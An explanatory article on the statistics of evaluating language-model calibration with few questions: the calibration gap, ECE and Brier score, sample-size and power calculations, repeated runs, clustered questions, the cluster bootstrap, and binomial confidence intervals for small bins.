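# Small-sample evaluations of model calibration: how many questions and which categories are needed to draw conclusions

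## What a calibration evaluation measures

A calibration evaluation compares the confidence an AI model assigns to its answers with how often those answers are correct. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are correct, its confidence matches its accuracy. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident, and a user who relies on its confidence to decide which answers to double-check will check too few.

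Weather forecasters studied calibration decades before machine learning researchers did, and one of their scores is still in use (Lane 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). AI researchers became much more interested after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image classifier of an older design with a much deeper one. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in eleven language models released between 2024 and mid-2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

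Good questions cost money, so specialised evaluations tend to be small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites FrontierMath, a benchmark created by more than 60 mathematicians. At the time, it had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Whether a few hundred questions split into categories can support a claim about calibration depends a good deal on the claim.

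### Twenty answers

Confidence here means the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is agreement between the two. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and uses four levels of confidence, five times each.

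| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

Each of the four upper rows is a bin, a group of answers with similar confidence whose accuracy the evaluator computes together. Real confidences rarely take only a few values, so a bin usually covers a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the evaluator represents it by its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. In the example, the point for 0.6 is above the diagonal (underconfidence) and the other three are below it (overconfidence).

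The simplest summary ignores the bins. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. Write cᵢ for the confidence of answer i, and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if not:

gap = (1/n) Σ cᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ = 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05

So the model is 5 percentage points overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues call this average difference "overconfidence", while Guo and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference within a single bin.

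Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the difference in each bin, drops its sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size. With nₘ answers in bin m, accuracy aₘ and mean confidence cₘ:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |aₘ − cₘ| = (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.15

That is three times the gap, because the underconfident bin now adds to the total instead of cancelling part of it. Because ECE ignores the sign, it cannot by itself distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one, so Michael and colleagues report both ECE and the gap.

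The Brier score, the old forecasting measure, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The four groups contribute 1.00, 1.25, 1.40 and 0.85, for a total of 4.50. Dividing by 20 gives 0.225.

Lane sets out the standard way to split that number into miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for the uncertainty in the outcomes. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, here 0.025. Resolution is how far the model's confidences separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, computed as the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. In the example, each bin's accuracy is 0.1 away from the overall 0.70, so resolution is 0.01.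 The uncertainty term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Combining the three terms gives the original number, 0.025 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.225.

A model that answered the same questions equally well but gave a confidence of 0.70 every time would have a slightly better Brier score, 0.21, and a gap and an ECE of zero. However, its confidence scores would not help identify the six wrong answers.

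### When the measures disagree

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6, and gets 75 right in each group. It is 15 points overconfident on the first group and 15 points underconfident on the second, so its gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is zero, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. A second model gives confidence 0.9 on all 200 questions and also gets 150 right. It has the same ECE and the same Brier score, 0.21, but its gap is +0.15. An evaluator who reported only the gap would call the first model well calibrated, and one who reported only ECE or the Brier score could not distinguish the two models. Lowering every confidence by 15 points would calibrate the second model, but it would leave the first model's ECE at 0.15 and make that model underconfident on average.

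ECE also misses errors in opposite directions when they cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 0.75 on every question, and gets 60% right on the hard half and 90% on the easy half. It is 15 points overconfident on the hard half and 15 points underconfident on the easy half, but all its answers share one bin whose accuracy is 0.75, so the gap and ECE are both zero. Only splitting the questions by difficulty reveals the error. Overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones is a common pattern. This kind of cancellation is the main statistical reason for having categories, and it means that a low ECE on a mixed set does not guarantee good calibration on any part of it.

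The Brier score can mislead in another way, because it depends mostly on accuracy. A model that always gives 0.85 and is right 95% of the time is 10 points underconfident but scores about 0.06, while a perfectly calibrated model that always gives 0.70 and is right 70% of the time scores a worse 0.21. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that scores of this kind do not measure calibration directly. A low Brier score indicates that the forecasts are good overall, but it doesn't establish that the confidence levels are right.

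### Where the confidence comes from

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a number, reading the probability it assigns to the tokens (word fragments) of its answer, or asking the same question many times and calculating the share of replies that agree. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) names all three. These measures are not interchangeable, and comparisons between them can depend on details of the method. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers fixed across 20 pairings of model and dataset and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. In 8 of the 20 pairings, that change reversed whether the stated number or the token probability had the lower ECE. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared the three kinds of confidence on 50 graduate-level science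 questions and found differences too small, relative to their uncertainty, to distinguish them.

### The questions are a sample

Nobody running an evaluation cares about those 50 questions, or those 20, for their own sake. They stand for a larger population of questions that the evaluator might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds his whole treatment on this picture, in which the questions are random draws from an unseen pool and the true score is the average over the pool. Another draw would have given another score. The typical distance between the score and the true value that this causes is the standard error. For accuracy a on n independent questions it is

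standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

which for the 20 answers is √(0.70 × 0.30/20), or about 0.10. To halve it takes four times as many questions.

A 95% interval is usually approximated as the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. For the model in the example, the interval for accuracy runs from about 0.50 to 0.90. The gap of +0.05 has a standard error of about 0.11, so its interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The 20 answers are therefore compatible with both a badly overconfident model and a clearly underconfident one.

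The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If many evaluators each drew their own questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be lower than 95%. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulation. They picked true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated thousands of artificial datasets from them, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is modest, but it grows as the sets get smaller, and the bins and categories of a calibration study often have far fewer than 100 questions.

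Power, which is calculated before a study begins, is the probability that the study will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%. If a model is 5 points overconfident and its answers scatter as in the example, a study of 100 questions has a standard error of just under 5 points on the gap, and its 95% interval will exclude zero on the overconfident side only about 18% of the time. The rest of such studies would find no significant overconfidence, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of good calibration.

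All of this assumes independent draws, and that assumption can fail badly. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a small mathematics model on sets of 100 school problems built from templates, where problems from the same template differ only in names and numbers. The standard deviation of accuracy across draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. Some of that difference arises because the pool of templates is limited, which shrinks the lower figure, but most of it arises because ten variants of one problem carry little more information than the problem itself. The formula above would give both sets nearly the same standard error.

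An interval applies only to the population the questions came from, and no formula can remove this limit. If someone wrote 200 chemistry questions, the interval applies to chemistry questions of the sort that person writes. Extending the result to law or medicine is a judgement that the statistics do not support.

### What a study may set out to show

People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from calibration data, and some kinds draw on far more of the questions than others. The table shows this for a study of 300 independent questions, spread evenly over ten bins and six categories, with answers that scatter roughly as in the 20-answer example.

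| Conclusion | Answers behind it | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | all 300 | ±5.5 points |
| Accuracy at one confidence level | about 30 in the bin | ±16 points if accuracy is 0.7 |
| The whole calibration curve | ten bins of about 30 | an interval of that order at each of ten points |
| Average overconfidence in one category | 50 | ±13 points |
| Difference in overconfidence between two models | 300 from each | ±8 points if their results are unrelated, less if they tend to miss the same questions |

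The same 300 questions can therefore be enough to tell whether a model is 10 points overconfident on average, but too few to tell whether it is 10 points overconfident on history. Measuring each of the six categories as precisely as the whole set would take 1,800 questions. The assumption that answers are spread evenly across confidence levels is also optimistic, since models often give most of their answers at the top one or two levels, leaving the rest of the diagram nearly empty.

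Medical statisticians, who validate risk predictions for patients, have long ranked calibration claims by strictness. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish calibration in the mean, which only compares the average prediction with the overall rate of events, from stricter kinds, including one that requires the predicted risk to match the observed share at each level of risk. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, which plots the observed share against the predicted risk. If the same minimum applied to a language model that is right 80% of the time, it would take about 1,000 questions to get 200 wrong answers.

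Comparisons between models can require just as many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 969 questions. He assumes that each question yields a graded score with no random variation between answers. If each model instead gives a single right-or-wrong answer per question, the requirement rises to roughly 3,900, based on variances he uses elsewhere in the same paper.

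## Measuring average overconfidence, and why repeated runs do not replace questions

The calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is the easiest calibration measure to estimate well, because every answer in the study contributes to it. The calculation starts with one number per question, the difference between confidence and outcome, dᵢ = cᵢ − yᵢ. A correct answer at 0.9 confidence gives −0.1, and a wrong one gives +0.9. The gap is the average of these differences, so if the questions are independent draws, its standard error is the standard error of any average:

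SE = sd(d)/√n

Here sd(d) is the standard deviation of the n differences, which already accounts for any correlation between confidence and correctness. Combining separate standard errors for mean confidence and accuracy ignores that correlation and usually gives an interval that is too wide.

If a model gives the same confidence every time, only the outcomes vary, so sd(d) is √(a(1 − a)) for accuracy a. At 79% accuracy, the average Michael and colleagues found, that is 0.41. Confidence that is higher on correct answers lowers sd(d), and confidence that varies independently of correctness raises it. Readers can calculate sd(d) from a published Brier score and gap, since sd(d)² is almost exactly the Brier score minus the square of the gap.

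With a standard deviation of 0.41, the precision of a study depends on its size as follows.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Smallest gap detected with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 | ±11.4 | 16.2 |
| 200 | 2.9 | ±5.7 | 8.1 |
| 530 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | 3.6 |

The last column is wider than the interval for a reason that catches people out. About 258 questions give an interval of ±5 points, which sounds like enough to detect a 5-point gap. But if the true gap is 5 points, half of all such studies will estimate it at less than 5, and their intervals will include zero. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the interval and 0.84 for the power), which gives

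n = (2.8 × sd(d)/gap)² = (2.8 × 0.41/0.05)² ≈ 530

The formula is unreliable when a study contains very few wrong answers. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of answering 50 out of 50 questions correctly. All the differences are then −0.05 and their standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a zero-width interval at −0.05, which wrongly indicates that the model is underconfident.

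### Asking again or asking something new

Language models often answer differently when asked the same question twice, so evaluators commonly put the whole question set through a model several times, with each pass called a run. Three runs of a 200-question set produce 600 answers, but the table's precision for 600 questions does not apply, because the answers cover only 200 different questions.

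To see why that is wrong, split the variance of the differences into two parts. Each question has a long-run average difference, the one an evaluator would find by asking it endlessly. The question variance, σ²q, is how much these averages vary from question to question. The run variance, σ²r, is how much the difference on a single question varies from one run to the next. Miller derives this split for scores in general, and the same algebra holds for the calibration gap. With n questions and k runs,

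SE = √((σ²q + σ²r/k)/n)

Take σ²q = 0.13 and σ²r = 0.04, which add up to 0.17, the square of about 0.41.

| Design | Answers | Standard error | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run | 200 | 0.029 | ±5.7 |
| 200 questions, three runs | 600 | 0.027 | ±5.2 |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.025 | ±5.0 |
| 600 questions, one run | 600 | 0.017 | ±3.3 |

The second and third runs improve precision about as much as 37 extra questions would, and unlimited runs would improve it about as much as 62. For the same number of answers, new questions always give a more precise estimate than repeated runs, because both designs divide the run variance by the total number of answers, but only new questions also divide the question variance by that total.

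How much a study gains from repeats depends on how the variance divides between runs and questions, and that split can be quite different from the one in this example. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Runs then contribute 1/6 to the variance of the score and questions contribute 1/12. Getting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

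*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared several ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls when measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that first added questions and then, when there were no more to add, varied the wording of the prompt. If the repeats had been useless, using two thirds of the calls on them would have raised the error by a factor of about √3, or 1.7, so they seem to have reduced the error very little.

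*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of question-level results and found that variance between runs (prediction noise) typically exceeds variance between questions. This finding concerns the difference between two models on the same questions, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. That cancellation doesn't happen when measuring one model's calibration gap, so the finding doesn't show that repeated runs can replace questions there. The data also come entirely from correctness scores, so they don't show how confidence varies between runs.

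Repeated runs make sense when nobody can supply more questions, or when questions are expensive and answers are cheap. A standard result from survey sampling puts the most economical number of runs per question at √((cost of a question/cost of an answer) × σ²r/σ²q), where σ²r is the variance between runs and σ²q is the variance between questions. If an expert charges $50 to write and check a question and an answer costs 5 cents, the formula gives about 18 runs in the example. Repeated runs can reduce the number of questions needed by at most 24%, because the run variance is 24% of the total.

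To plan this way, an evaluator needs to estimate both variances from a pilot study. The variance of the question averages overestimates σ²q because it also includes σ²r/k, which the evaluator has to subtract. In one of Wang's tests of paired comparisons, with five answers per question, omitting this correction made the estimated question variance wrong by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

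Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not solve the problem. At temperature zero the run variance may vanish, but some or all of it can reappear as question variance. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always gives whichever answer it was more likely to give before. Its chance of being right becomes 0 or 1 on every question, so the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw something similar when comparing models on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test. Run variance made up most of the total at temperature 0.8 and question variance made up most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. In a calibration study, changing the temperature may also change the confidence and accuracy the study set out to measure.

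### What the spread across runs measures

Many published evaluations report the average over several runs, plus or minus the standard deviation of the run averages. For the 200 questions above, that standard deviation is √(σ²r/n) = √(0.04/200), or 1.4 points, but the real standard error after three runs is 2.7 points. Some evaluators also divide by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 0.8 points and makes the interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

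The spread across runs doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. If both models are deterministic, their scores are the same in every run, so the spread is zero. But a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because sampling the questions alone gives the number right a standard deviation of about 5.

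The spread across repeated runs is the right error bar when the questions tested are the only ones of interest, as in a driving theory test with a published question list, because there is no larger population of questions to account for. Few calibration studies meet this condition.

The standard deviation of three or five run averages is a poor estimate even of run noise alone. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and compared this estimate with one based on the scatter of answers within each question. Both measure the same quantity, but the estimate from the run averages had about 500 times the variance.

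Intervals for prominent benchmarks commonly reflect only the variation between repeated runs. Messing lists several examples and notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 system card that its method can make intervals too tight. He also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that models carry out by typing computer commands. The published intervals, which reflect reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. His own intervals, which accounted for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software that connects a model to the computer, separated none. He advises treating intervals from reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

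In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their chance of completing command-line tasks, and compared the predictions with success rates over 32 attempts per task. The gaps were 13, 22 and 38 points on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and 15, 24 and 41 points on a harder benchmark of 89 tasks. They conclude that overconfidence grows by 2 to 3 points on the harder benchmark.

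The best-calibrated model had a Brier score of 0.21 on the 100 tasks, so its sd(d) is at most about 0.44 and its gap is 13 points, plus or minus up to 9. That is enough to establish overconfidence, and the other two models have larger gaps. The results do not establish that overconfidence rose between benchmarks. If the scatter on the second benchmark is similar, the 95% interval for the change is as wide as ±13 points, and even an interval half as wide would be larger than the rise of 2 or 3 points. All three models moved in the same direction, but they faced the same tasks, so one unlucky selection of tasks could have moved all of them. An analyst who treated the roughly 3,000 attempts on each benchmark as independent would get an interval of about ±2 points and could conclude that the rise was real.

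Miller warns against this pooling. In the example with 200 questions and three runs, pooling gives a standard error of 0.017 when the true one is 0.027, and the 95% interval captures the true gap only about 78% of the time. The correct method averages the differences over the runs for each question, takes the standard deviation of the n averages, and divides it by √n. This includes both sources of variance without separating them.

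### Questions that belong together

A model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, and repeated runs of the same question are an extreme case of this problem. If a reading test asks five questions about each passage, a model that misreads a passage is likely to be confidently wrong on several of that passage's questions.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences d within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

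design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 questions in groups of five and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The study therefore provides as much information as about 111 independent questions (200/1.8), and the interval for the gap widens from ±5.7 to ±7.6 points. If ρ is 1, the 200 questions provide only as much information as 40 independent questions, one per group. The same formula applies to repeated runs, with ρ = σ²q/(σ²q + σ²r). In the earlier example ρ is 0.76, so 600 answers in groups of three provide as much information as about 237 independent answers.

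The correlation between questions in the same group varies a lot across question sets. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller compared standard errors that allow for groups with ones that don't. On RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, allowing for groups made the standard error only 1.1 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions provide as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large. The correlation is higher still in Qiu's template problems, where ten variants provided little more information than one.

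These figures are for accuracy. The correlation that matters for the calibration gap is between the differences d, and it could well be lower if a model's confidence is lower on all the questions about a hard passage. An evaluator has to estimate this correlation from the confidence data.

Paraphrases need the same treatment as repeated runs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions on each of two traits and put each question in six wordings. This gave 180 prompts per trait, but he treats the 30 questions as the independent units. If the correlation between responses to different wordings of the same question were 0.5, the 180 prompts would provide about as much information as 51 independent questions.

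The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For a set with 40 passages, it works like this:

1. Draw 40 passages at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every question and every run that belongs to each drawn passage, and compute the calibration gap.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

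Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, tested this method and several alternatives in a 2026 simulation where the true accuracy was 70%. Each group consisted of repeated runs of the same input. With 200 inputs and five runs each, resampling whole groups produced intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Resampling the inputs and then the runs within each input counts the run noise twice, so the intervals were about 30% wider and contained the true accuracy 98.9% of the time.

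A method that first reduced the five runs to their most common answer never captured the true value. A majority vote is right more often than a single answer, so this method was estimating the accuracy of the vote instead of the accuracy of single answers. A calibration study can easily make the same mistake by comparing a model's confidence in one answer with the accuracy of its majority vote.

Indeed's simulation is unusually favorable to repeated runs because its inputs hardly differ in difficulty. The correlation between runs was 0.025, so five runs cut the width of the interval by more than half. The engineers also estimated the correlation on real exam questions, for the difference between two ways of prompting a model, and it ranged from about 0 to 0.9.

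Resampling needs a reasonable number of groups. Indeed's engineers cite earlier statistical work in which resampling consistently understated the variance when there were far fewer groups than in the engineers' own simulation. Two hundred questions on eight passages are in effect a sample of eight passages, so the interval will probably be too narrow even after resampling.

### Error that more questions do not reduce

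The errors discussed so far shrink as the number of questions or groups grows, but some errors do not. An evaluator typically picks one wording for asking the model's confidence and, if the answers are free text, one model to grade them. Another reasonable wording or grader might have given a different gap between average confidence and accuracy on every set of questions.

In Messing's safety and ideology applications, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of prompt and judge. In the safety application, differences between three judge models, including their disagreements over particular items, made up about 60% of the variance of the average, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. In a simulation based on 4,676 contests between chatbots, the conventional 95% interval from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with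 a sample of 100 contests, but only 78% with a sample of 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt wordings. This is somewhat reassuring for multiple-choice calibration studies, but overconfidence also depends on stated confidence, which may be more sensitive to wording than accuracy is, as Kim and Kang's results for token probabilities suggest.

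Suppose the average gap varies across wordings of the confidence request with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 1,000 questions and one wording, the interval is ±2.5 points for the gap under that wording, but ±6.4 points for the gap over wordings in general. Randomly assigning one of five wordings to each question narrows the interval for wordings in general to about ±3.7 points, with no extra calls to the model.

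### When the confidence itself comes from repeated answers

When a study measures a model's confidence by the share of its replies that agree, that share is also an estimate. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, the share among ten replies has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The usual way of estimating a model's confidence from repeated replies is also biased. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that this method uses the same replies to choose the most common answer and to measure how common it is. An answer that is overrepresented by chance is more likely to be chosen, so the measured share is too high on average. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the most common answer's average share is 62% among ten replies and 54% among 100,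 although the true figure is 50%. The bias almost disappears when one answer is far ahead. On close questions it adds directly to the calibration gap, and using more questions does not reduce it.

Their remedy is to choose the answer with one batch of replies and measure its share in a second batch. That share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives the chosen answer. It can be lower than the share of the model's most common answer, because the first batch sometimes picks a different one, but the chosen answer is the one that is checked for correctness. High agreement does not show that the answer is correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

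Removing the bias is enough for measuring the calibration gap, because the remaining noise averages out over questions. With ten replies in the second batch, this noise raises the required number of questions by roughly an eighth. The noise causes a bigger problem for any measure that sorts answers by confidence. For example, a model that gives its chosen answer 70% of the time on every question and is right on 70% of questions is perfectly calibrated. With ten replies, about 15% of the questions will show an agreement of 0.9 or more by chance, and the model will look at least 20 points overconfident on them. Another 15% will show 0.5 or less, and the model will look at least 20 points underconfident on those. The calibration gap is still zero, but the expected calibration error is 0.11 however many questions the study has.

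Repeated answers can also improve the measure of correctness that confidence is compared with. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that for many purposes the useful quantity is how often a model would get a question right, and they compute the Brier score against that rate. A single reply gives only a very rough estimate of it. If the true rate is μ, the rate measured from k replies has variance μ(1 − μ)/k, and this variance raises the Brier score by the same amount on average.

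Yang and colleagues settled on 100 replies per question to balance cost and reliability, and simple arithmetic supports a number of that order. With Miller's evenly spread difficulties, the inflation averages 0.033 for five replies, 0.017 for ten and 0.002 for 100. Some of the best scores Yang and colleagues report are below 0.02, so with ten replies the inflation could be as large as the score. Evaluators who cannot collect 100 replies can estimate the inflation from the replies they have and subtract it. The ordinary Brier score, computed against single answers, does not have this bias, and repeats reduce only the part of its standard error that comes from variation between runs.

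## Confidence intervals for accuracy when a bin holds few questions

The calibration gap uses every answer in a study, but each point on a reliability diagram uses only the answers in its own bin, which may be very few. Suppose a model answers ten questions with a stated confidence of 95% and gets nine right. Its accuracy is 90%, five percentage points below its confidence. One more correct answer would have put it five above. With ten answers, accuracy moves in steps of ten percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model's point can't fall on the diagonal here.

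To interpret such a point, an evaluator needs an interval for the model's accuracy over all the questions it would answer with this confidence. Several statistical methods can produce one, but with ten answers their intervals differ a lot.

### Nine correct out of ten

The usual interval of plus and minus 1.96 standard errors is called the Wald interval, or normal approximation:

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/10) = 0.9 ± 0.186

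If a model answers nine of the ten questions in a bin correctly, the 95% Wald interval for its accuracy runs from 71% to 109%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The lower limit is also too high, because the formula computes the standard error as if the true accuracy were 90%, and results vary more when the true accuracy is lower. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would get at least nine of ten right about 9% of the time, yet the interval excludes 65%.

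The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects this by computing the standard error separately for each candidate accuracy. It includes every accuracy θ that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed 0.9:

(0.9 − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/10

Solving this quadratic gives a formula for k correct answers out of n, with z = 1.96:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

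For nine correct answers out of ten, the centre is (9 + 1.92)/(10 + 3.84) = 0.789. The half-width is (1.96/13.84) × √(0.9 + 0.96) = 0.193, so the interval runs from 60% to 98%. The centre is below 90% because the formula in effect adds about four imaginary answers, half of them correct.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the accuracy p at which nine or more correct answers would have a probability of only 2.5%:

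10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.555

If a model answers nine of the ten questions in a bin correctly, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the accuracy p at which the probability of nine or fewer correct answers is 2.5%. Solving 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.997.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior over possible accuracies, which has about as much weight as one extra answer counted as half right and half wrong. After nine correct answers and one wrong one, the distribution becomes Beta(9.5, 1.5). Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, 0.619 and 0.989, are the ends of the 95% interval.

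| Method | 9 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 61.9% to 98.9% | 78.3% to 100% |

When all ten answers are correct, the Wald standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0 and the interval has no width, a problem that can also affect the calibration gap. The interval therefore excludes 95%, even though a perfectly calibrated model with 95% confidence in each answer would get all ten right about 60% of the time. The other three intervals all include 95%.

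Bowyer and colleagues computed Wald intervals for language models' accuracy on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. On both tests, some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range.

The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample of ten correct answers also contains ten correct answers. The cluster bootstrap works well for the overall gap, but this is a reason not to apply it separately to each small bin. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes adding one or two imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures to the data before resampling, which gives the interval some width.

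### How often the intervals capture the true accuracy

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the Wald interval's coverage and found it erratic as well as low. When the true accuracy is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 answers but 91.9% with 40. With 100 answers, coverage is 95.2% if the true accuracy is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. The jumps occur because n answers can produce only n + 1 different intervals. A tiny change in the true accuracy can move it outside one of these intervals, and coverage then drops by the full probability of getting the number of correct answers that produces that interval.

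They also checked textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe. A common one requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Even in very large samples that satisfy this rule, coverage can fall to 87.5%. Requiring ten of each raises the figure only to 92.6%, and a bin where the model is right 95% of the time needs 200 answers to meet that stricter rule.

Bowyer and colleagues also used a simulation to compare the Wald interval with its alternatives. For each of 100 true accuracies, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated this five times. The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage, most severely in the smallest datasets. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider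 than necessary.

The Wald interval covers the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, but an exact calculation for the same design with ten questions gives about 77%. When true accuracies are spread evenly, all 11 possible scores on ten questions are equally likely, so 2 datasets in 11 have every answer right or every answer wrong. In those datasets, the Wald interval has zero width and always misses the true accuracy.

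These figures average over all accuracies, so they are too favorable for calibration work. Language models tend to give high confidences and are often right, so many of their bins are near the top of the accuracy range, where the Wald interval performs worst. The next table gives exact coverage when the true accuracy is 95%.

| Answers in the bin | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
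| 10 | 40% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 30 | 78% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 97% | 98% | 93% |

### Which interval to use

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find that these two nearly match the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two correct and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the Wald formula. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless an analyst needs a guarantee that coverage never drops below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

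The main argument against the Jeffreys interval is that, for some sample sizes and true rates, it never contains the true rate. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) found this problem, although the interval's average coverage was closer to the target than that of any other method tested. Brown and colleagues prevent the problem at the extremes by extending the interval to 100% when every answer is correct, as in the table for ten out of ten. Software that uses the plain percentiles of the Beta distribution may not do this.

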